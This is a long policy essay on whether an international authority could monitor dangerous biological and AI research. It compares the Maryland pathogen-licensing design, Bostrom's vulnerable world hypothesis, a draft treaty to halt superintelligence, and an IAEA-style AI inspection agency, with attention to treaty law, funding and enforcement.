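# Could a global authority monitor dangerous research? Consent, funding, coverage and enforcement

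## What a world authority over dangerous research would be

A world authority over dangerous research is a proposed international body that would know, in near real time, what research capable of causing mass death is under way in every country, and could stop it. No such body exists. Today's arms control agencies look for weapons and the materials used to make them. A research authority would differ mainly in that it would monitor research itself, most of which is lawful, useful and done by people with no wish to hurt anyone.

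The idea of a world authority over dangerous research is about as old as the atomic bomb. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that science was destabilising society and wanted a single world government with a monopoly on military force, as Sundaram recounts in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023). By 2003 John Steinbruner, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, was presenting a much narrower plan at scientific meetings. He proposed that an international body of scientists and public representatives authorise certain biomedical research in advance. Genome Biology (2003) reported that his audiences usually disliked the plan. In 2007 he and three colleagues published a full design. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general case. He hypothesised that a civilisation which keeps inventing will sooner or later find a technology that destroys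 it by default, unless it first acquires far stronger policing and global governance. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects advanced AI to endanger human survival, drafted a treaty that would apply similar controls to AI.

### Which research

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much of biology fits that description, so a workable proposal has to cover only a small part of it. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues (2007) would reserve international control for work that could put an appreciable fraction of humanity at risk. They judge a pathogen by how readily it spreads and how badly it injures its host. Anthrax usually kills people who inhale it unknowingly, but it seldom passes from one person to another. Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of those who caught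 it, and in some outbreaks each patient infected two or three more. Smallpox work would therefore fall under an international body, while anthrax work could stay with national ones. The international body would also oversee any project that might create a pathogen significantly more dangerous than those now known, even though a pathogen that does not yet exist cannot be listed. Steinbruner and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is weak in one respect, because scientists have no agreed measures of the two properties and would find it even harder to predict how far a given project would change them.

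For AI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draw the line by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out new models trained with that much computing. A number is easier to write into a treaty than a judgement about virulence, but it goes out of date as better methods get more capability from the same amount of computing. The draft therefore restricts research into those methods too, where the boundary is again unclear. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, separates controlled research,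 which continues under monitoring, from banned research, which stops, and deliberately leaves open which work belongs in each category.

### Four powers

People who argue about "international control" of research often mean different things by it. One of them is setting standards, which means writing the rules that laboratories should follow. The World Health Organization has done this since 1983 with its laboratory biosafety manual, but governments don't have to follow it.

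Licensing is a much bigger step, because someone outside the laboratory decides in advance whether a project may go ahead. It has been done internationally on a tiny scale. After the eradication of smallpox, two repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia, kept authorised stocks of the virus, and since 1999 a WHO committee has reviewed proposals to work with it. As of 2007, Steinbruner and colleagues knew of no American or Russian scientist who had violated the committee's recommendations, even though the WHO resolutions behind them have only political force. This record is encouraging, but it covers only one virus, two sites and two governments that had already agreed to the arrangement.

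Monitoring means checking what a site actually does. An inspector may visit once a year or may have continuous access, meaning a near real-time view through cameras, sensors or data feeds. Diplomats use "verification" to mean the whole process of gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement.

Punishments for violations include withdrawing a scientist's licence, imposing trade sanctions and, at the extreme, using military force. International agencies have very little power to impose them. They report what they find, and governments decide how to respond.

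An agency can have any one of these powers without the others, and a government that welcomes common standards may still refuse to let foreigners license its laboratories. Much of the argument over whether a world authority is "realistic" depends on which of the four powers the speaker means.

### Six requirements

For maximum effectiveness, Steinbruner and colleagues wrote, an oversight system would need:

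- implementation in every country;
- application without exception to all scientists who do the relevant research;
- adequate finance;
- efficient organisation;
- appropriate legal authority;
- credible provisions against misuse of that authority.

The list is a good test for any research authority, in AI as well as in biology. Its first two items sound alike but are separate requirements, since a treaty could cover every country and still exempt their military laboratories. The United States left a similar gap at home, where the board it created in 2004 to advise on dual-use biology had no remit over classified work. The last item is in tension with the others, because the more an authority can see and stop, the more damage it could do in the wrong hands. Steinbruner and colleagues thought that keeping the authority within bounds would probably be harder over the long run than catching cheats.

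They also knew that many readers would think the whole scheme improbable, and some undesirable. They replied that anyone with a categorical objection must propose an equally effective alternative. That asks too much of the critics. A design that no important state ratifies protects nobody, so the fair comparison is between what each scheme would achieve in the form governments would actually adopt. The six requirements describe the most effective system, but an authority that fails one of them might still be worth having.

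### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Most schemes run into trouble over legal authority, because international law has no legislature. A rule about laboratories becomes binding in stages. Diplomats negotiate a text, and governments sign it to signal that they intend to join. Signing also obliges them not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Each state then ratifies the treaty, making it binding on itself through its own domestic process. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A state that has ratified is called a state party, and the treaty enters into force once enough states, or certain named ones, have ratified it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies these rules, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Arms control treaties also usually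 let a party leave, often at about three months' notice.

Even a ratified treaty binds laboratories only through national law. Scher points out that the AI draft requires each party to ensure it "prohibits and prevents" restricted research but includes little about penalties. Prosecutors and judges in each country would decide the rest. Steinbruner and colleagues expected that an American scientist whose project the international body had refused would have a constitutional right to appeal in American courts, and that a ruling against the body could cause trouble for the whole system.

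Sovereignty, in law, is a state's supreme authority over its own territory. The UN Charter treats all members as equally sovereign and bars the organisation from intervening in essentially domestic matters. A government that admits inspectors under a treaty is using its sovereignty to consent, so it keeps that sovereignty. In practice, states are not equally able to refuse. A small country that depends on foreign trade or aid may find refusal too damaging, whereas the United States or China can refuse nearly anything. The Maryland design relies on the kind of pressure small countries face. Steinbruner and colleagues wanted the obligation to join to become so insistent that every country would feel enormous pressure to ratify. It is hard to see who would apply that pressure to the great powers, so the plan works only if they already want the treaty.

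Three parts of UN procedure matter for what follows. The first is the system of assessed contributions, the compulsory shares of an organisation's budget that members owe under an agreed scale. For the UN's regular budget, each share depends mainly on national income. A member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but the UN has few other ways to collect the money.

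Another is the consensus rule, under which one objecting state can block a decision. In 1996 India used it to block the text of a nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote. India has never signed the treaty and is not bound by it.

The Security Council is the main exception to the principle of consent. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can bind all states and authorise sanctions or force, whether or not the target has ratified a relevant treaty. In 2004 it used this power in Resolution 1540 to require every state to take measures against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United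 States. The Council could therefore give a research authority binding power over most states, but each of these five could veto its use against itself, and most frontier AI development takes place in two of them.

### The bodies that already exist

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, is the closest working model of international monitoring. It uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its legal authority to do this comes mostly from agreements that states without nuclear weapons must make under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

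The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does similar work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors visit sites that governments have declared. A member state may also request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state at short notice, but Scher notes that none ever has.

The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO), based in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions. Its treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The organisation has no right to send inspectors until the treaty is in force.

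The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate and sets no limits on research with biological agents. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), using figures from 2019, puts its support unit at three people, compared with about 500 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

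The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency in Geneva, coordinates the response to outbreaks and advises governments on laboratory safety. An annex to its guidance document *Responsible Life Sciences Research for Global Health Security* summarizes the Maryland design. But WHO has no role in licensing research outside smallpox.

None of these bodies holds all four powers, and nobody coordinates them. In a survey for the Global Challenges Foundation, Rhodes and Kemp examined eight hazards, from AI and pandemics to asteroids and super-volcanoes, that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of humanity. They found separate treaties with different memberships and mandates, often with no clear means of enforcement. No international law directly governed the development of human-level AI, and no central body had the power to foresee such hazards or coordinate responses to them. Governments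 have discussed AI a good deal since 2019 but have not created such a body.

### Three positions and five disputes

Advocates of a strong authority want a treaty body that can license and halt the most dangerous work in every country, with continuous access to the sites where it happens. Advocates of a narrow inspection agency would have it check only a short list of activities, in states that have agreed to let it in. Critics of any world body think it unattainable, dangerous or both, and would rather rely on national law, agreements among a few governments and the habits of scientists. Sundaram regards those habits as a neglected means of steering research.

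They disagree over five questions. Would the states with the most advanced laboratories consent, and to which of the four powers? Who would fund the authority year after year, when its largest contributors could stop paying? Could it reach every country, when everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant (the weakest-link problem) and dangerous biology "doesn't take large-scale labs", as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama remarks in Stanford CDDRL's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research*? Who would run the monitoring, and how much could inspectors see without exposing commercial or military secrets? And who would act against a violator, especially one with a veto?

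## The case for a strong authority with continuous access

Bostrom makes the most general argument for a strong authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks what would happen if a future invention of any kind made mass destruction easy or tempting, and what institutions could cope with it. The detailed designs come from the Maryland group for biology and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for AI.

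### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have never been especially careful about what they drew.

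His main example is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but he imagines that a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If governments had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have tried to guess the reason. Governments could have confiscated glass, but fragments would have remained for years, and extortionists and nihilists would have used them to destroy cities.

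The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. In its exact form, it holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features of the present world:

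- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

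He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He claims only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

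### Four ways a technology could devastate the world

In the "easy nukes" case, the danger comes from individuals or small groups. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

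A "safe first strike" would tempt governments instead. During the Cold War, missile submarines made it very hard for either superpower to destroy the other's arsenal in one blow. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side attacked first might have survived, and fear of being attacked could have been enough to start a war. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI in the same category. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

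In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is. Billions of people driving cars and heating houses could then together devastate civilisation, without anyone intending harm or racing a rival.

Bostrom's last case is an accident that careful people fail to foresee. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A decade earlier, their predecessors had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right.

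Prior review of experiments might catch an accident of this kind, but it would do little to prevent a first strike, which the people in charge would launch deliberately.

### Why Bostrom thinks milder measures fail

Stopping all technological development would require ending nearly all inventive activity worldwide. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing particular technologies while speeding up the defences against them, a policy he calls differential technological development. For example, governments could discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. But the policy mostly delays the danger, and it fails where destruction stays easier than defence.

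Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. A short calculation gives a figure in that range. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation if at least *N* people wanted to use it, and that *N* is equally likely to fall within each power of ten. If 8,000 people would use it, about one in a million worldwide, the dangerous values of *N* run from 1 to 8,000, which spans 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the group to 4,000 removes 0.3 of a power of ten, which cuts the risk by about 8 per cent (0.3/3.9).

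Other measures fail for simpler reasons. Keeping a discovery secret does not stop someone else from making it. Controls on materials work for plutonium but would not work for something as common as glass. Deterrence does not work on people who don't mind being caught, and one careful laboratory achieves little if careless ones later do the same research.

That leaves extremely effective policing within states and effective governance above them. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately and offers the details only as illustration, but he thinks such a system may soon be feasible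 for less than 1 per cent of world output.

A government with perfect surveillance of its population could still launch a nuclear first strike. To prevent that, Bostrom wants an institution able to order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, with inspections as intrusive as necessary.

If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to police its own population almost perfectly, and some would refuse, perhaps because their constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom argues that even one refusal would be unacceptable, because that state, however well governed otherwise, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The argument therefore calls for a global authority, since one that reached all but three countries could leave much of the danger in place.

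Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He says little about the difficulties, discusses dangers such as despotism only briefly, and doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. His argument also doesn't require a treaty body. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be sufficient. Anyone who cites him in support of a UN agency therefore has to show separately that such an agency could do the job.

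Bostrom's panopticon also differs from a research authority because it is meant to detect people using a dangerous discovery, whereas the authority would try to control how the discovery is made. Bostrom does allow for this earlier stage. For some years, only specialists in a particular type of laboratory might be able to use a new biological technique, and screening them more closely could lower the risk while governments prepared a more lasting solution. A research authority makes most sense during that period, when the danger is still confined to laboratories that inspectors can find.

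### Drift or shock

Bostrom sees two ways governments might come to accept surveillance on this scale. They might drift into it as cameras and data analysis get cheaper and companies and police forces find them useful, until the panopticon is only a small step away. Or a disaster might persuade them. He suggests that after a few great cities had been ruined, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such unmistakable warnings, the will to act may never form.

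He doubts that the world can safely wait for the shock. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A published biological discovery could be turned into a recipe for misuse within hours or days. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance, leaving it mostly unused, and requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could operate it. He admits that this would still risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

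Drift explains the growth of surveillance better than it explains global governance. Bostrom sees a much faster trend towards states monitoring their own citizens than towards any authority over states. A research authority would therefore have to arise mainly from shocks. One moderate shock came in 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. Steinbruner and colleagues complained in 2003 that the American response was distinctly national. Congress tightened controls on access to pathogens within the United States, while the government urged other countries to adopt largely voluntary measures. The government also paid for far more research on the same pathogens. Bioterrorism funding at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, went from $53 million in 2001 to a requested $1.9 billion for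 2007. The attack was far smaller than the destruction of a city, but it shows that a frightened government may prefer to build up its own laboratories rather than submit them to anyone else's control.

### A licensing system for biology

In the Maryland design, Steinbruner and colleagues began with a more ordinary worry than the apocalyptic residual, that well-meaning scientists might create something terrible by mistake. In their best-known example, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice inserted a gene for an immune-system protein, interleukin-4, into the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The experiment's publication in 2001 raised the question of whether the same change would work in smallpox, and one of the researchers, Ian Ramshaw, called for an international committee to advise scientists in his position.

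The proposed Biological Research Security System would have three tiers, all working to internationally agreed standards. The last column of the table counts the American facilities whose work would have fallen wholly within each tier, based on a survey of American journal articles from 2000 to mid-2005.

| Level of concern | Example of work covered | Who decides | Time limit | US facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
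| Potential | Making an unlisted microbe more virulent | Local Pathogens Research Committee | 45 days | 231 |
| Moderate | Turning a listed agent such as anthrax into a powder | National Pathogens Research Authority | 60 days | 14 |
| Extreme | Any work with smallpox; making a listed agent resistant to vaccines | International Pathogens Research Authority | 45 days | 12 |

Another 53 facilities did work in more than one tier, so the international share would have been somewhat larger than 12. In all, the system would have covered 310 American facilities and 2,574 researchers, and affected less than 1 per cent of American publications on bacteria, viruses and prions.

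Before starting work, a scientist would need a personal licence. This would require technical qualifications, biosecurity training and a background free of problems such as past safety violations. The laboratory would also need a licence, and officials would vet its cleaners and secretaries. Each project would then need advance approval. Reviewers would ask whether a safer method could give the same result, whether the agent already exists in nature, whether defences against it are lacking, and how easily someone could use the findings to make a worse pathogen.

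A project of extreme concern would pass through the local and national bodies to the International Pathogens Research Authority, with a statement of support from the national reviewers. Its senior scientists would appear before a committee of up to 15 scientists and security experts. If the committee approved the project, the laboratory would send regular reports, and the authority could read its notebooks, interview its staff and take samples. Scientists who strayed substantially from the approved plan could lose the right to do such work. The authority would have a legal right to the information it needed about these projects, overriding commercial secrecy and national security.

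Continuous access is a smaller part of the design than "global monitoring" suggests. Steinbruner and colleagues say that the authority could confine extreme work to a few designated sites. There it could record every entry, film the work areas continuously, monitor the equipment electronically and require several people to be present, as in nuclear weapons work. They do not propose cameras for the lower tiers, which hold most of the laboratories.

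The data system leaves even more to national control. Each institution, each national authority and the international body would keep its own secure server. Information would pass upwards when a project needed higher review, but a higher body could not look into a lower one's server without permission. Steinbruner's group built a prototype from open-source software, partly to allay fears of hidden features. This arrangement guards against snooping by the international body, but leaves it dependent on what states choose to send. A government could mislabel a dangerous project, or never enter it, with little risk that the database would reveal this.

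They answer that concealment leaves traces. Reviewers could compare a laboratory's reports with its publications, patent applications and partners' records, and an unexplained gap would be easier to notice once everyone else was reporting routinely. They also argue that such routine disclosure protects more than adversarial inspection after an accusation. That seems right for carelessness, their main concern. The argument is much weaker for a state determined to hide a programme, and for that case they look to the UN Security Council.

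They also suggested that the authority could fund research on diseases that matter most to poor countries, which would otherwise see little reason to join. This would add to the hundreds of millions of dollars a year they expected oversight to cost. No existing organisation seemed suitable. The World Health Organization had some of the expertise, but lacked the mandate, security staff and legal staff. The idea of a dedicated body returned after the covid-19 pandemic began, in a 2022 call for the United Nations to create an International Pandemic Pathogen Agency.

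Steinbruner's plan met hostility at scientific meetings, and Brickley reports in *Science police needed?* that even voluntary self-regulation drew criticism among scientists. It was therefore hard to persuade them to accept a world body that decided in advance what they could investigate. By 2007 his group thought scientific opinion had become more favorable, because a US National Academy of Sciences panel had endorsed tiered review of dangerous experiments in 2003. But that panel relied mainly on review within scientists' own institutions, which scientists could accept while still opposing a committee abroad with the power to refuse permission.

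### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues would go further than the Maryland group, because they want to stop the development of AI systems far more capable than people. They believe that developers are not on course to learn how to control such a system, and that building one would plausibly lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards it until the work could proceed safely, which might take decades.

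The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues propose a small council so that it can change the rules quickly. They calculate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. The two countries would therefore bring in nearly all others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers failed.

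Monitoring would begin with the specialised chips used to train AI. Intelligence and police agencies in the member countries would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, while the coalition tracked new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard AI chip made by Nvidia, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, to check whether their owners were training new systems or only running existing ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might replace some of the inspections. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China would also gather their own evidence, since neither would be likely to rely on an international agency's findings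 alone.

Restricting research is harder, because a better training method can exist in a few people's heads. To restrict it, the coalition would rely on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge several other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, secrets might leak during inspections, and the agreement could make some forms of authoritarian takeover easier. They also acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

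The case for their plan depends on how likely disaster is, not on anyone wanting mass destruction. The danger comes from companies and governments with ordinary motives, each afraid of falling behind, much as in Bostrom's first-strike case. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They argue that even 10 per cent would be intolerable by the standards of the nuclear industry. The comparison is not quite fair, because reactor engineers can draw on decades of operating records, while the survey collects personal judgements about something that has never happened. Still, if so many specialists give such numbers, the lack of a record is a poor reason to dismiss their estimates.

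### Do the premises hold?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable apocalyptic residual, but he offers no count. His best evidence is that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, in his view, would probably have used them. Steinbruner and colleagues, however, knew of no sign, as of 2007, that any small group had ever attempted wanton destruction on the scale of a society-wide epidemic. A defender of Bostrom's view can reply that people seldom attempt what they cannot do, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence of how many would try if it became easy. Fewer such people are also needed for a catastrophe as weapons become more destructive. The "easy nukes" scenario takes hundreds of people, each destroying a city. If a pathogen could kill billions, even one such person in a billion would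 be too many, because that is still about eight people.

The reply is sound, but it isn't enough to make Bostrom's case for universal surveillance, because those eight people must also have the skill. Steinbruner and colleagues point out that terrorists have to hide, so they cannot produce the basic science themselves and must get it from legitimate researchers. As long as that remains true, watching certain laboratories achieves much of what watching everyone would. The most determined known effort to make pathogens more dangerous was a government's. Former Soviet scientists described engineering a strain of anthrax that killed vaccinated hamsters. This history supports the Maryland group's insistence on including military laboratories more than it supports putting a tag on every citizen.

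Governments and funders have sometimes chosen not to pursue a line of research, a choice the urn metaphor also leaves out by treating discovery as a blind draw. In 1976, American guidelines prohibited six types of genetic engineering experiment, and the ban was relaxed once the work appeared safe. In 2005 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, banned proposed gene-transfer studies with smallpox but let other smallpox research continue. Bostrom accepts part of this point. He amends his metaphor by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and he argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if every possible technology will arrive eventually.

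Defenders of a strong authority can answer that these were easy cases, with few laboratories and little money at stake. Restraint in one country may also move the work elsewhere. Of 224 manuscripts on controlled pathogens submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals in 2002, slightly more than half had authors from outside the United States. The risk that work will move is a good argument for common rules, but it does less to show that they are needed urgently, because the hypothesis doesn't include a date for a black ball. One three centuries away would be a weak reason to build a world authority now. Bostrom's best answer is that nobody can know how much warning there will be.

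The most important question for policy is whether modest measures would be enough. Bostrom shows that they cannot protect against every possible invention, including one made of glass and batteries. But among the technologies now in dispute, training a frontier AI system takes thousands of expensive chips, and work on the worst pathogens takes trained people and specialised laboratories. For such cases, Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial steps, such as background checks, better tracking of materials and equipment, and having a few closely watched companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Steinbruner and colleagues likewise expected national and local oversight to cover most of what their full system would involve.

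Bostrom notes that a malicious scientist can look for the country with the laxest rules, and Steinbruner and colleagues feared that rivals would imitate secret national programmes that were exempt from outside review. Both problems call for common standards and some outside scrutiny of the most dangerous sites, but they would justify universal surveillance only if the necessary skills and equipment became so easy to obtain that there were no longer any particular sites to watch.

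## The case for a narrow inspection agency built on consent

Supporters of a narrow agency want it to inspect only the largest and most dangerous sites, in states that have agreed to inspections. Governments would declare what those sites were doing, and the agency would check the declarations. It might also help to write standards. It would not decide which projects could go ahead, and it would report violations without punishing anyone.

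The main argument for such an agency is that governments have accepted similar ones before. Nuclear and chemical inspectors work under treaties that their host governments ratified, whereas international review of research before it begins exists only for smallpox. Consent also gives an agency legitimacy that an imposed one would lack. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses nuclear safeguards as a model for AI, rates their legitimacy as adequate because nearly every state has joined by treaty. A weak agency is also easier to trust, because a corrupt inspectorate could leak secrets but could not shut down a country's laboratories.

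### A few large sites

A short list of inspection sites suits AI well, because training the most capable systems takes so much equipment. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thought that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield projected that by 2030 the largest training run might use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much power as a city of a million people uses, which would make the site hard to hide. Llerena's *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argued for sorting AI systems by risk, so that international rules would exempt minor uses and developers would know which rules applied to them.

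Staffing is another reason to keep the list short. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspecting data centres is already feasible, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A modest inspectorate could visit the largest clusters of chips, but not every building with a few racks of them.

In biology, the obvious candidates for inspection are the maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories, which handle dangerous pathogens that have no vaccine or treatment. The world has dozens of them, and RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) points out that no international rule requires governments even to report them. Only three countries with such laboratories had national policies for supervising dual-use research, and none of the laboratories in the survey RAND cites had signed up to the voluntary international standard for managing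 biological risks. An agency that only kept a register and visited each laboratory would therefore add something new.

In *How to stop the next pandemic before it begins* (2026), Steven Quay, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls on the United Nations to mandate inspections of high-containment laboratories, common standards for reporting infections that staff catch at work, and controls on the materials and machines used to synthesise deadly pathogens. Companies that make DNA to order would have to verify their customers, much as banks do. Countries would keep the power to refuse projects. In the United States, Quay would give that power to a new board, independent of the agencies that fund or perform the research, and make its decisions public and binding.

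Quay believes covid-19 came from a laboratory. That remains in dispute, but his proposal doesn't depend on it, because an infected technician could start an outbreak whatever happened in 2019. The "mandate" he wants is a harder problem, because any enforcement rules added to the Biological Weapons Convention would bind only the members that ratified them, unless the Security Council imposed inspections without a veto. His inspectorate would probably have to start with the countries that volunteered. It would also miss work done outside high-containment laboratories, and Quay observes that gene synthesis and cheap equipment have lowered the barriers that once confined dangerous research to major powers. His controls on suppliers are meant to fill that gap.

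### An AI agency in five phases

Belfield wrote his plan in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. It describes four institutions, including an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would develop safety standards, monitor compliance with them and help more countries share in the benefits of AI. National regulators would decide whether companies could begin their largest training runs, and governments would punish those that broke the rules.

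Sharing benefits gives countries without frontier laboratories a reason to consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield also proposes a companion agreement under which members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that did not comply with the agency's safeguards.

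The agency would take shape in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the newest models, with particular attention to whether they help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and warnings, such as the date on which a company intends to start training. When they agree on the best way to run a test and all use it at home, they have in effect created an international standard.
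3. Governments use the AI summits, a series that began in Britain in 2023, to agree on levels of risk and on the precautions each level requires. A permanent secretariat follows up their promises between meetings.
4. Monitoring begins with documents. The agency checks whether companies have published the policies they promised, and compares these with national law and the institutes' findings. Later it tries remote checks on chips, using cryptography to avoid revealing what the chips are computing.
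5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

Much of the plan's appeal is that its early phases need no new treaty. Critics of copying the IAEA often object that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the tests in these early phases will produce the missing evidence. The first phase has largely happened, since by mid-2026 British and American institutes were regularly testing frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies.

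The later phases depend on national regulation, which has been less steady. Belfield relied partly on a 2023 American executive order that required developers to notify the government of their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before Belfield posted the paper. When an important government withdraws its rules, an international agency has fewer national rules to harmonise.

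### Why inspections come last

Belfield puts inspections at the end partly because governments and companies have often resisted them. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War. When the superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s, each checked on the other using satellites, seismographs and intelligence, none of which required the other's permission. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have trade secrets too, and Belfield wants pilot projects to show that inspectors can do their work without leaking them.

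The order also makes technical sense. Inspectors in the fifth phase would mainly check that the remote monitoring could be trusted, so the monitoring has to be in place first.

Belfield's precedent is the IAEA, which opened in 1957. Its model agreement for comprehensive inspections, INFCIRC/153, came thirteen years later, in the early 1970s. Drafting it took less than a year. Most of the delay arose because countries had no general duty to accept inspectors. The IAEA's founding statute allowed it to inspect projects it had assisted or facilities that governments chose to submit, but joining the agency did not oblige a country to open its whole nuclear industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty created that obligation for states without nuclear weapons when it took effect in 1970. Negotiators could then settle what inspectors would be allowed to see, and industrial countries such as West Germany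 and Japan pressed for limits to protect their companies.

This history supports Belfield's sequence, but it also shows that the sequence leaves out an obligation to admit inspectors. Technical cooperation among safety institutes could prepare the methods for inspecting data centres, but it would not by itself create that obligation. The nuclear agency needed a second treaty to do so.

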